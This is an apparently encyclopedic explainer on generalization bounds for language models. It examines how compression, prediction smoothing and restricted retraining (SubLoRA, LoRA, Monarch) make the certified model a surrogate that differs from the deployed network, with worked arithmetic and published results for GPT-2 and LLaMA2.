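# Certifying a compressed surrogate instead of the deployed language model

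## What a generalization bound certifies, and for which model

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how badly a trained model can do, on average, on data outside its training sample. Computing one requires the model's score on the sample, the sample's size and some measure of the model's complexity. Since the end of 2023, researchers have computed somewhat informative bounds for large language models. These bounds nearly always apply to an altered version of the model. Someone has rounded its weights to a few bits each, trained it in a restricted form, trained a second model to imitate it, or mixed its predictions with random guessing.

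In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) call the model with a tight guarantee the surrogate and the model one wants to know about the target. They remark that most bounds for deep networks either are uninformative for medium-to-large models or apply only to a modified version of the model. For a language model, the target is the trained network at its original numerical precision and with its original output probabilities. Users may interact with neither model. The deployed system runs the weights in a numerical format that may differ from the original, often after further training, and adds a prompt and a rule for picking words.

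### Log loss, risk and confidence

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. GPT-2, a small model released by OpenAI in 2019 and used in much of this literature, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The usual score is the log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits, and zero gives an infinite loss. Papers report the average over tokens as "bits per dimension", which for text means bits per token.

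The empirical risk is the model's average loss on the training sample. The population risk is its expected loss on new data from the same source, which nobody can compute because only a sample from that source is available. The empirical risk is a biased estimate of the population risk, because training picks a model for doing well on the sample, and a sufficiently flexible model could do that by memorizing.

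A generalization bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the population risk is at most the empirical risk plus a penalty. With δ = 0.05, if someone collected a new corpus many times and trained and compressed a model each time, the inequality would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. This does not imply that 95% of the model's outputs are good, or that any single output is.

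### The penalty and the code length

The bound behind most of the language-model results is short. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, state it as

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \Delta \sqrt{\frac{\ln 1/P(h) + \ln 1/\delta}{2m}}$$

Here *h* is a model, *R(h)* its population risk, *R̂(h)* its empirical risk, *m* the number of independent data points, and Δ the width of the range of possible loss values. The prior *P(h)* is the weight the researcher assigns to *h* before looking at the data. The weights of all the models that training could produce add up to at most one.

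For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities) limits the chance that the empirical risk understates the population risk by *t* or more to exp(−2*mt*²/Δ²). The proof sets a separate margin *t(h)* for each model so that this chance equals *P(h)* times δ, which makes the margin larger for models with a lower prior. Since the priors sum to at most one, adding these chances over all models shows that the chance of any model exceeding its margin is at most δ. The bound covers every model at once, so it applies even if the model is chosen after seeing the data.

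The prior comes from file compression. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes a code that represents each model as a string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. The values 2^(−length) then sum to at most one, so they can serve as a prior. In practice, a model that takes *C* bits has ln 1/*P(h)* of at most *C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C*, where the small second term accounts for encoding the length. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) observed in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* that any compression scheme implicitly assumes some models are more plausible than others, since a good scheme gives the likely ones short codes. Every choice made after seeing the data also adds bits. If a researcher tries 64 settings from a list drawn up beforehand and reports the best one, identifying it takes 6 extra bits.

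As an example with round numbers (the arithmetic is this reference's own), suppose a model compresses to one million bits and the sample holds ten million independent documents. One million times ln 2 is about 693,000. The term for the length adds 28, and ln(1/0.05) adds 3. Dividing the total by twenty million, twice the number of documents, gives 0.0347. The penalty is the square root of that, about 0.19 of the loss range. If the loss is the share of next tokens the model gets wrong, the range is 1, so a model that gets 60% wrong on the sample has a certified population error of at most 79%. Halving the penalty would require a quarter of the bits or four times as many documents.

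*R*, *R̂* and *P* in the formula all refer to the same *h*. The million bits decode to one particular function, and the prior weight belongs to that function. Rounding a network's weights and compressing the result gives a code for the rounded network. The proof applies to that network and does not cover the original, which has its own, far longer code.

The theorem also applies to the original model. Computers store weights at finite precision, so, as Lotfi and colleagues point out, every network in actual use belongs to a finite set of models. But the penalty for the original is too large for the bound to be useful. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which take up about two billion bits at 16 bits each. With ten million documents, the penalty is more than eight times the loss range.

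A bound is vacuous when it is no better than the score of uniform random guessing. For log loss, that score is the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 15.62 bits per token for GPT-2. Lotfi and colleagues report a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits for the ordinarily trained GPT-2, although the model scores 4.35 bits on validation text. Their best surrogate of the same size has a non-vacuous bound of 12.12 bits and a validation score of 10.53. The ordinary model's validation score is equivalent to guessing among about 20 equally likely tokens, while the surrogate's bound guarantees only the equivalent of guessing among roughly 4,500. A non-vacuous bound can therefore still be weak, and here the surrogate that has one predicts much worse than the ordinary model. The bound formula also requires the log loss to have a finite range, so these bounds mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution.

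### Documents or tokens

The formula requires independent data points, but the words in a text depend on one another. Lotfi and colleagues first handled this by treating each document as one data point. The loss on a document is its average log loss per token, and *m* is the number of documents. The left side of the inequality is then the expected loss on a new document from the same source, which is close to what a layperson would take "works on new text" to mean.

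Documents are often longer than a model's context window, so a variant of the bound uses fixed-length chunks of the corpus instead. These can be drawn independently however similar they are to each other. But the randomness now comes from sampling a fixed, finite corpus, so the bound applies to the average over that corpus and not to new text from the wider source. For the best surrogate, the two versions give 12.12 and 12.09 bits, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which guarantee it refers to.

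Documents are scarce compared with tokens. OpenWebText, the corpus in these experiments, has about 9 billion tokens, and a later corpus named Amber has 1.2 trillion. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to let every token count. At each position in the text, take the loss the model would expect to suffer if the next token were drawn again from the true source given everything before it, and subtract the loss it did suffer. Given the preceding text, this difference averages zero, like the gain from one round of a fair game. A running sum of such differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality does for martingales what Hoeffding's does for independent quantities. The rest of the proof goes through as before, with the result

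$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i}) \mid x_{<i}\right] \le \hat{R}(h) + \hat{\Delta} \sqrt{\frac{\ln 1/P(h) + \ln 1/\delta}{2m}}$$

where *m* now counts tokens and Δ̂ is the root mean square of the loss ranges at the individual positions. The gain is large. The million-bit model of the earlier example, with 9 billion tokens, would pay 0.006 of the loss range instead of 0.19, and with 1.2 trillion tokens a code of 120 billion bits would cost no more than the million-bit code did with ten million documents. A later paper, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), keeps the martingale approach but proves a new inequality that also rewards a model whose loss varies little from token to token.

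The left side is now an average over the contexts *x*<sub>&lt;i</sub> already in the sample, with only the next token redrawn. Suppose the corpus contains a news article. The bound covers the model's loss on a different forty-first word after the article's original first forty. It does not cover the forty-second word of that altered article, because the sample does not contain the new context. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound ensures nothing about data with different contexts. A user's question is usually a context outside the sample, and so is almost any text the model has begun to write.

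They offer two reasons to think the quantity is informative anyway. The first is that the next token is often hard to predict even when the context is familiar, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model cannot score well on redrawn tokens by repeating the ones in its training data. This seems right, and it rules out pure memorization as an explanation of a good bound. The second is that they approximated the left side for GPT-2 models of various sizes, using another language model (LLaMA2-7B) as a stand-in for the true source, and found correlations of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity on other test sets. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the published test results cover four sizes of one model family, and bigger GPT-2 models do better at nearly everything, so almost any sensible measure of quality would correlate with them. The restriction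 to contexts seen in training hardly matters in some applications. When biologists use a model to propose changes to existing antibody sequences, for example, the starting sequences can come from the training data, so the bound is close to the one they want.

### How certifying an altered network began

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces the practice to 2002, when John Langford and Rich Caruana applied PAC-Bayes bounds to small neural networks. A PAC-Bayes bound is related to the formula above, but it certifies a probability distribution over models, and its penalty grows with the distance between that distribution and one fixed beforehand. Langford and Caruana titled their paper "(Not) bounding the true error" because their bound held for a network with random noise added to its weights rather than the original network.

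Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied the method to networks with up to 2.4 million parameters. They trained each network on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to distinguish low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Then they looked for the broadest distribution of weights around the trained solution that still classified well, and certified a classifier that draws new weights from that distribution for every prediction. The bounds on its error were between 16% and 22%, while its error on held-out images was roughly 3%. The bound was vacuous for a network fitted to random labels, which cannot predict new labels better than chance. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledged that they had certified the randomized classifier rather than the original trained network, and closed by remarking that "going from stochastic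 networks back to deterministic ones may require additional structure".

A year later Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, replaced the noise with compression. They showed that noise injected at one layer of a trained network fades as it passes through later layers, so each layer can be simplified without changing the outputs much. They then bounded the error of the simplified network by counting its parameters. In the first remark after their theorem, they acknowledge that the framework proves generalization only for the compressed network, unless one can show that the two networks have similar loss at every possible input and not just on the training set. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, extended these bounds to the original network. Zhou and colleagues had already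 listed Arora and colleagues' bounds as vacuous on both of the standard image benchmarks they considered, so the extension gave a proof for the original network but not a usable figure.

Zhou and colleagues obtained usable figures for compressed networks by running off-the-shelf compression and putting the file size into the bound. On handwritten digits, they removed all but 1.5% of a network's weights, stored the rest with 4 bits each, and certified an error below 46%. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified an error below 96.5%, where random guessing errs 99.9% of the time. They also added noise to the surviving weights to save bits, so both compression and noise separated the certified classifier from the trained one. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered the two figures to 11.55% and 94.1%,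 mainly by making the compressed networks smaller, with the digit network shrinking from 6.23 to 0.38 kilobytes.

These authors wanted to explain why networks with more parameters than data points do not simply memorize. A compressed version of such a network that provably generalizes is evidence about that, so the substitution did little harm. As Arora and colleagues say, held-out data establishes generalization easily enough in practice. The substitution matters when someone reads the bound as a certificate for a product. The same substitution appears in work on language models. In *Requential Coding* (2026), the certified code lengths belong to distilled student models, while the test losses shown beside the bounds come from models trained normally.

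### The inference from surrogate to deployed system

Read as a certificate, a bound of this kind supports an argument that people seldom write out:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the surrogate's population risk is below a known number.
2. The target resembles the surrogate.
3. So the deployed system behaves acceptably.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands. "Resembles" has to mean something measurable on inputs from the population, not only on the training sample, and the bound has to include the measured difference. A transfer bound does this by showing that the target's risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus a difference between the two. It would settle whether the average loss transfers, but not whether the predictions do, since two models can have the same average loss and be wrong about different tokens.

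Log loss measures how well a model predicts text on average. To conclude from it that the model behaves acceptably, one needs a premise that connects this average to the behavior in question, such as refusing a dangerous request. That behavior may depend on inputs so rare that they barely affect any average. Lotfi and colleagues caution that generalization bounds may fail to capture many facets of language models, and give biases as an example.

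The argument also requires the deployed system to be the target, or close to it in the relevant respect, after any changes the company has made to the numerical format, weights, prompt and sampling rule. Users' inputs must also come from the source that supplied the sample or, for a token-level bound, be contexts that the sample already contains.

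## Mixing predictions with a uniform distribution

The penalty in a compression bound is proportional to Δ, the range of possible losses. Log loss has no upper limit, because a model can assign the actual next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. A very rare token with an enormous loss could therefore account for most of the population risk without ever appearing in the sample.

Any single network has a largest possible loss, because it can receive only finitely many inputs. Lotfi and colleagues considered using this limit but rejected it because it grows exponentially with the number of layers and is far too large for a language model. They also saw no well-understood pattern in how often large losses occur, like the patterns that make bounds possible for some regression problems. So they changed the model's predictions, and wrote that their bounds are "not of the original model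 but instead on a smoothed version of it".

Unless a source is named for them, the worked figures below are this reference's own arithmetic.

### The cap on the loss

Prediction smoothing mixes the model's probability for each token, *p*<sub>θ</sub>, with an equal share for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the uniform part has weight α, the smoothed probability is

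$$p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = (1-\alpha)\, p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

No token can now have a probability below α/*V*, so no loss can exceed log₂(*V*/α). At the other end, a token the model was certain of has a smoothed probability of 1 − α + α/*V*, so the smallest possible loss is slightly above zero. The distance between the two ends is

$$\Delta = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right)$$

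The LLaMA2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so with α = 0.01 the cap on the loss per token is 21.6 bits. A perfectly predicted token has a loss of 0.0145 bits. Mixing changes the network's output probabilities but not its weights.

### Choosing alpha

A larger α lowers the cap but takes probability away from the tokens that the model predicts well. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values between 0.0001 and 0.5. As α increases from the smallest value to the largest, the loss range for GPT-2's vocabulary narrows from 28.9 to 15.6 bits, while the extra loss on a well-predicted token rises from almost nothing to 1 bit. They treat α as one more parameter of the model, so they can choose it after training as long as the code length includes the 3 bits needed to specify one of the eight values.

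The best α depends on the penalty's share of the range. For a model that compresses to one million bits, the penalty is about 19% of the range with ten million documents. Of the eight values of α, 0.25 then gives the lowest total, assuming smoothing raises every token's loss by the maximum amount. With nine billion tokens, the penalty is about 0.6% of the range, and the best α falls to 0.005. Counting tokens instead of documents therefore also lets the certified predictions stay much closer to the model's own.

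A single α for the whole corpus is also wasteful, because the next token is much less certain in some contexts than in others. In their token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues added a small output layer that reads the context and sets a separate α for each position. The token-level bound already allows the range to differ between positions. They trained this layer after the rest of the network, on part of the training data, to minimize an upper bound on the population risk instead of the empirical risk alone. The resulting bound was noticeably lower than the one from the best single α in a list. However, the final bound alone does not show how heavily the certified model smooths its predictions in any particular context.

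*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* replaces the search with a formula. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the complexity per token, which is the model's code length in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) plus a small term for the confidence level, all divided by the number of tokens. One part of the penalty in that paper is $\mathcal{C}$ times the cap. Smoothing also raises the empirical risk, but by a limited amount. Since *p*<sub>θ</sub> is at most 1, the smoothed probability is at least 1 − α + α/*V* times the original one. The two costs together are therefore at most

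$$-\ln\left(1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{V}\right) + \mathcal{C}\,\ln\frac{V}{\alpha}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

$$\alpha = \frac{V\,\mathcal{C}}{(V-1)(1+\mathcal{C})} \approx \frac{\mathcal{C}}{1+\mathcal{C}}$$

This value depends on the size of the code and not on the losses, so specifying it takes no extra bits. At this value, the two terms add up to at most $\mathcal{C}\ln V + \sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}$.

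The paper illustrates its bound with a model that has 20 training tokens per parameter and stores each parameter in 3 bits. For this model, $\mathcal{C}$ is about 1/9 and α is about 0.1. The paper's experiments use 4 bits per parameter, and the formula then gives an α of about 0.12. Both values are much larger than the 0.005 in the million-bit example because a model with this many parameters per token has a much longer code relative to the amount of data.

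### Other ways to limit the loss

Clamping raises any probability below a fixed floor to that floor. Bazinet and colleagues present both clamping and smoothing, and use smoothing with α = 0.001 in their experiments on image classifiers, which caps the loss at 9.21 nats when there are ten classes. Their method certifies target networks without retraining or compressing them, but the certificates for log loss cover the networks' smoothed loss. In an experiment on product reviews, they instead used the Huber loss, which cannot exceed 0.18 in their setting. This required no change to the model's probabilities, but a bound on the Huber loss is not a bound on log loss.

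Other papers assume a limit on the loss. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) assumes that each individual model's loss is bounded over its inputs, the kind of limit that Lotfi and colleagues found too large to use. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) gives each token an energy *E* and makes its probability proportional to exp(−*E*/*T*), where *T* is a temperature. If every energy lies between −*B* and *B*, the loss has a range of at most ln *M* + 2*B*/*T*, where *M* is the vocabulary size. The paper also assumes that ln *M* is at least 3*B*/*T*. Together, these assumptions keep the probability of every token below roughly one over the cube root of *M*, which is less than 3% for a vocabulary of 50,000. Language models often give a single token a probability of 90% or more, so the result as stated does not cover them.

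Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) still use smoothing in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. They obtain bounds through a proxy model, in which a second network rewrites the language model's internal activations as combinations of a few features. They write that this lets them certify "the original model's performance without degradation". But they define the loss with smoothed probabilities throughout, for both the original model and the proxy, so their certificate covers the original weights with smoothed predictions.

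### Average log loss does not carry over

A certificate for the smoothed version of a network does not necessarily imply anything about the same network without smoothing. For average log loss, smoothing adds at most log₂ 1/(1 − α) bits to the loss on any token, so a limit on the unsmoothed loss implies a limit on the smoothed loss. No inequality gives the reverse, so a certificate for the smoothed network does not limit the unsmoothed loss.

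Suppose one token makes up 1 in 10,000 of all tokens, and the model assigns it almost no probability whenever it occurs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and α = 0.01, the smoothed model's loss on each occurrence is 21.6 bits, which adds about 0.002 bits to its average loss no matter how small the original probability is. Without smoothing, the token adds 0.1 bits to the average if its probability is 2^−1,000 and 100 bits if it is 2^−1,000,000. If the probability is zero, the average is infinite.

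In their token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for Markov chains to compare with GPT-2. These chains predict the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens in the training text. A continuation that never occurred there gets a probability of zero, so they smoothed the chains with α = 0.1. The smoothed chain that looks back one token has a non-vacuous bound of 10.5 bits. Without smoothing, its population risk is infinite if the true source ever produces a continuation missing from the counts, and ordinary text surely contains such continuations.

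A neural network rarely gives a possible token a probability of exactly zero, and for a well-trained network the average smoothed and unsmoothed losses are probably close. But a bound on the smoothed loss doesn't show that they are, and a small test sample can miss the tokens on which the two losses differ greatly. A sample of 10,000 tokens, the number on which Lotfi and colleagues evaluate the empirical risk, has a 37% chance of missing a token that occurs once in 10,000.

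The problem comes from averaging. For a single token, anyone who knows α and the smoothed probability can recover the original:

$$p_\theta = \frac{p_h - \alpha/V}{1-\alpha}$$

Near the cap, however, a tiny change in the smoothed loss corresponds to an enormous change in the original loss, and the average smoothed loss does not show how many tokens are near the cap or how close they are to it. The main theorem of *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* could mislead a reader on this point because its formula for the smoothed model mixes losses instead of probabilities. If that formula were right, one could recover the average original loss by subtracting a constant and dividing by 1 − α. The formula appears to be a slip, since the lemma the theorem relies on and that lemma's proof both mix probabilities.

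### Rankings carry over exactly

The top-*k* error is the share of positions at which the true next token is not among the model's *k* most probable tokens. Within a given context, smoothing multiplies every probability by the same positive number and adds the same constant. The order of the tokens does not change, so the top-*k* error doesn't either. This remains true when α varies with the context, because α is still the same for every candidate token at a given position. (In practice, rounding may create ties among extremely improbable tokens.)

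A bound on top-*k* error doesn't need smoothing. The error at each position is either 0 or 1, so its range is 1, and Lotfi and colleagues point out that their token-level bound applies to it directly. For a LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters and weights rounded to 2 bits, they obtain a bound of about 47.5% on top-1 error, which is how often the model's first choice is wrong. This bound holds for the rounded network with its own unsmoothed probabilities, but it doesn't cover the network before rounding.

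### Limits on the typical loss carry over

For the same rounded model, the bound on the smoothed average log loss is 4.28 bits per token. This implies no limit on the unsmoothed average, but it does limit how many tokens can have a high loss.

By Markov's inequality, the share of cases in which a non-negative quantity reaches *t* or more is at most its average divided by *t*. The average smoothed loss is at most 4.28 bits, so at most half of the tokens can have a smoothed loss above 8.56 bits. At least half therefore have a smoothed probability of at least 2^−8.56, or about 1 in 377.

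The unsmoothed probability of these tokens is even higher, because smoothing pulls every probability toward 1/*V* and theirs are above 1/*V*. If the smoothed probability is 0.265%, the recovery formula gives an unsmoothed probability of 0.268% for α = 0.01 and 0.294% for α = 0.1. The unsmoothed probability is at least 0.265% for any α, which is useful when α is unknown or varies with the context. As with any token-level bound, "half of the tokens" refers to next tokens redrawn in contexts from the sample.

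Other thresholds work the same way up to the loss of a uniform guess, which is 14.97 bits for this vocabulary. At most 29% of tokens can have a smoothed loss that high, so the unsmoothed model gives at least 71% of tokens a better probability than uniform guessing would. The guarantee is much weaker for the remaining tokens. If α is 0.01, an average of 4.28 bits doesn't rule out that nearly 20% of all tokens are at the cap, where the unsmoothed probability could be zero.

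### Sampled text

To draw a token from the smoothed model, one can first flip a biased coin. With probability 1 − α the token comes from the original model, and with probability α it comes from the whole vocabulary at random. Over a text of *L* tokens, the chance that every token comes from the original model is (1 − α)^*L*. In that case the two models can produce exactly the same text, so the probability of any event in the text (that it contains a particular phrase, say, or answers a question correctly) differs between them by at most

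$$1-(1-\alpha)^L$$

This limit grows quickly with the length of the text:

| α | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the bottom row, which corresponds to the illustrative $\mathcal{C}$ of 1/9, one token in ten is drawn at random from about 50,000 word pieces. A 50-token passage would contain five random tokens on average, and the original model would have to continue from contexts it would almost never have produced. For some events, the actual difference is close to the limit. A random token nearly always makes no sense in its context, so if the original model writes coherently, the chance that the smoothed text contains nonsense is nearly equal to the chance that it contains a random draw.

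For unwanted behavior, a different version of the inequality is sometimes more useful. At each step, the smoothed model gives every token at least 1 − α times its original probability, so the original model's probability of any event in *L* tokens is at most the smoothed model's probability divided by (1 − α)^*L*. With α = 0.001 and 500 tokens, the bound is 1.65 times the smoothed model's probability, so a behavior that is rare in the smoothed model would also be rare in the original. With α = 0.1 and 100 tokens, the factor is about 38,000, and the bound is useless unless the behavior is extraordinarily rare in the smoothed model. Both cases require knowing how often the smoothed model shows the behavior, which a bound on log loss does not provide.

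A researcher who cares about sampled text can choose a smaller α than the one that minimizes the bound. The bound rises slowly as α shrinks, because the cap grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Keeping the difference below 1% over 500 tokens requires an α of about 0.00002. For the million-bit model with GPT-2's vocabulary and nine billion tokens, this would raise the sum of the smoothing loss and the penalty from about 0.15 to 0.19 bits per token. With ten million documents, the increase would be over 2 bits per token.

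The effect of smoothing on the generated text also depends on how the system picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, smoothing doesn't change the text, because it preserves the ranking of tokens. If it draws only from the 50 most probable tokens, it discards nearly all of the uniform part, because 50 tokens out of 32,000 receive less than 0.2% of it.

### Smoothing as a proof device

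One could object that nobody intends to deploy the mixture and that smoothing is only a step in a proof. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* similarly describes earlier work as using smoothing to construct bounds while evaluating the unsmoothed model. The paper goes further by removing α from the final formula, so the empirical risk on the right-hand side is the original model's. A small α also seems to have a negligible effect on the average loss. At α = 0.01, smoothing adds at most 0.0145 bits to the loss on any token.

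This is correct for top-*k* error, which α does not affect, and for limits on the typical loss, where removing the smoothing only improves the result. For sampled text, it is correct if α times the length of the text is well below 1, but the values of α that minimize a bound often fail this condition for texts of ordinary length. For average log loss, it is wrong, at least as a claim about what the theorem guarantees, because the left-hand side is still the risk of the smoothed model even after α is removed from the right-hand side.

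Smoothing can also loosen the bound noticeably. In the paper's illustration, the bound exceeds the empirical risk by about 1.8 nats per token. Smoothing accounts for 0.47 of this, rounding the weights for about 0.1, and the term $\mathcal{C}\ln V$ for about 1.2. According to the paper, the smoothing term could exceed $\mathcal{C}\ln V$ for very large models under a different complexity measure. The paper describes the smoothing term as pessimistic and says a more sophisticated treatment of the unbounded loss could probably improve it.

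Much of the looseness in the bound seems to come from the last line of the proof, which replaces the exact penalty, $(1+\mathcal{C})\ln(1+\mathcal{C}) - \mathcal{C}\ln\mathcal{C}$, with the simpler but larger $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}$. When $\mathcal{C}$ is 1/9, the exact penalty is 0.36 nats instead of 0.47. When $\mathcal{C}$ is 0.001, it is 0.008 instead of 0.045, so the exact penalty falls almost in proportion to $\mathcal{C}$. Keeping the exact expression would therefore improve the bound without a new method. But α would stay the same, so the certified predictions would be no closer to the model's own.

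## Certified models trained separately from the original

Prediction smoothing doesn't change a model's weights, so it doesn't shorten the model's code. Some researchers get a short code by training another model from scratch in a way that keeps its description small. This surrogate has the same or nearly the same architecture as the target, but its weights come from a different training run. The worked figures below are this reference's own arithmetic unless a source is named.

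### Training in a small random subspace

In December 2023, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. Their method, SubLoRA, combines two ways of training a large network through a small number of adjustable values.

SubLoRA uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which engineers normally use to fine-tune a finished model without adjusting all its weights. LoRA keeps each weight matrix fixed and trains a correction to it, which is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. A typical matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries. A rank-4 correction multiplies a 768-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-768 matrix, and together these have 6,144 entries. SubLoRA applies such corrections during pretraining, so the fixed matrices contain random numbers. Lotfi and colleagues corrected only the output layer and some of the matrices in the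 attention layers. The feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in each block, kept their random starting values. At rank 4, this leaves about 350,000 adjustable values in a network of 124 million parameters.

The other is subspace training, which *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* had combined with quantization before. Each of the 350,000 values becomes a fixed random combination of the entries of a shorter vector *w*, and training adjusts only *w*. The weights of the whole network are then

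$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw)$$

where θ₀ stands for the random starting weights and *P* for the fixed random matrix that turns *w* into corrections. A random seed chosen in advance regenerates both of them, so the code only has to describe *w*.

Lotfi and colleagues tried vectors with 5,000 to 200,000 entries. Near the end of training, they rounded every entry to one of 11 or 17 shared values and kept training so that the network could adapt. They then encoded the entries with arithmetic coding, which gives more frequent values shorter codes. Even 200,000 entries with 17 possible values take at most about 820,000 bits, or 100 kilobytes, compared with about two billion bits for the full network. They searched 576 combinations of settings, and recording the chosen one adds ten bits.

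### Results for GPT-2

The table shows their results for GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, where each data point is a document. The validation losses are for the models with the best bounds on log loss.

| Training method | Bound on log loss (bits per token) | Validation log loss (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
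| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
| Uniform random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 | 99.99% |

The surrogate's certified loss is 7.77 bits above the ordinary model's validation loss. Only about 1.6 of these bits are the gap between the surrogate's bound and its own validation loss. The other 6.2 bits arise because the surrogate is a much worse model. A sharper theorem applied to the same surrogate could therefore close only a small part of the distance. Lotfi and colleagues chose this surrogate for its bound, and less severe restrictions gave lower losses but larger penalties. A sharper theorem could help more if it reduced those penalties enough for a less restricted surrogate to have the best bound.

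*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* compares text sampled from an ordinary GPT-2 with text from the surrogate, a SubLoRA model. GPT-2 wrote a sports article in reasonable sentences, though it repeated itself and confused its facts. The surrogate produced strings of common short words, punctuation marks and fragments. The paper lists as a limitation that the SubLoRA model often writes ungrammatical text.

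The top-1 bound guarantees that the surrogate's first choice is right at least 3.6% of the time. A program that always predicted "the" would probably do about as well. The guarantee on log loss is similarly modest. In their token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues recomputed the SubLoRA bound for the 124-million-parameter transformer with tokens as the data points. They got 10.49 bits, almost the same as the 10.5-bit bound for a Markov chain that predicts each token from only the previous one.

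The surrogate seems to use word order. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, all the bounds got worse and the bound on top-1 error became vacuous. But the bounds on log loss and top-100 error stayed non-vacuous, so a model can have a non-vacuous certificate of this kind without learning anything about how words combine into sentences.

### Starting from a pretrained network

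SubLoRA certifies lower error rates when θ₀ is a pretrained network instead of random numbers. Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, training 30,000 parameters, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA). Starting from pretrained weights, they certified error rates of at most 35.27% on QQP and 38.89% on CoLA. The bounds from random weights were 71.72% and 53.42%, which are vacuous because random guessing errs half the time.

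The surrogate contains the whole pretrained network, but the pretrained weights add nothing to the code length as long as they do not depend on the fine-tuning data. Anyone who decodes the surrogate already has those weights, so the code describes only the change that fine-tuning makes. The guarantee is narrower as a result, covering performance on one task and not the quality of pretraining. It also applies to a network fine-tuned through 30,000 values, whereas fine-tuning in the usual way would produce different weights.

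### Looser restrictions

Counting tokens instead of documents allows much longer codes, so Lotfi and colleagues could drop the random subspace and train far more values in each layer.

They compared three ways of building a large weight matrix from fewer numbers. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, which has just over a million entries, shows how they differ:

- LoRA adds a low-rank correction to the fixed random matrix. A correction of rank 32 has 65,536 adjustable values.
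- A Kronecker product replaces every entry of one small matrix with a copy of another small matrix, multiplied by that entry. Two 32-by-32 matrices are enough to fill the large one, so there are 2,048 adjustable values. Factors of unequal size can have many more.
- A Monarch matrix is the product of two matrices that are zero outside a row of blocks along the diagonal, with a fixed reordering in between. With 32 blocks of 32 by 32 in each, there are 65,536 adjustable values.

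After training, they quantized the values and compressed them with arithmetic coding, as in SubLoRA. The bounds for GPT-2 small on OpenWebText were much lower than before:

| Restriction on the weights | Bound on log loss (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 7.65 | 75.87% |
| LoRA | 7.85 | 78.15% |
| Kronecker | 8.03 | 80.80% |
| Kronecker with random subspace | 10.02 | 88.75% |
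| SubLoRA | 10.49 | 90.44% |

A loss of 7.65 bits equals guessing among about 200 equally likely tokens, compared with 4,500 for the original SubLoRA bound. The two guarantees differ in kind, because the token-level bound covers only contexts from the sample. Adding the random subspace to the Kronecker form raised the bound by 2 bits, since the shorter code no longer made up for the worse predictions. The looser restrictions probably contributed most to the improvement over SubLoRA. Lotfi and colleagues also extended the LoRA corrections to every linear layer, changed how the network encodes word positions, and let the amount of smoothing vary from token to token, but making these changes to SubLoRA itself lowered its bound only from 10.49 to 10.44 bits.

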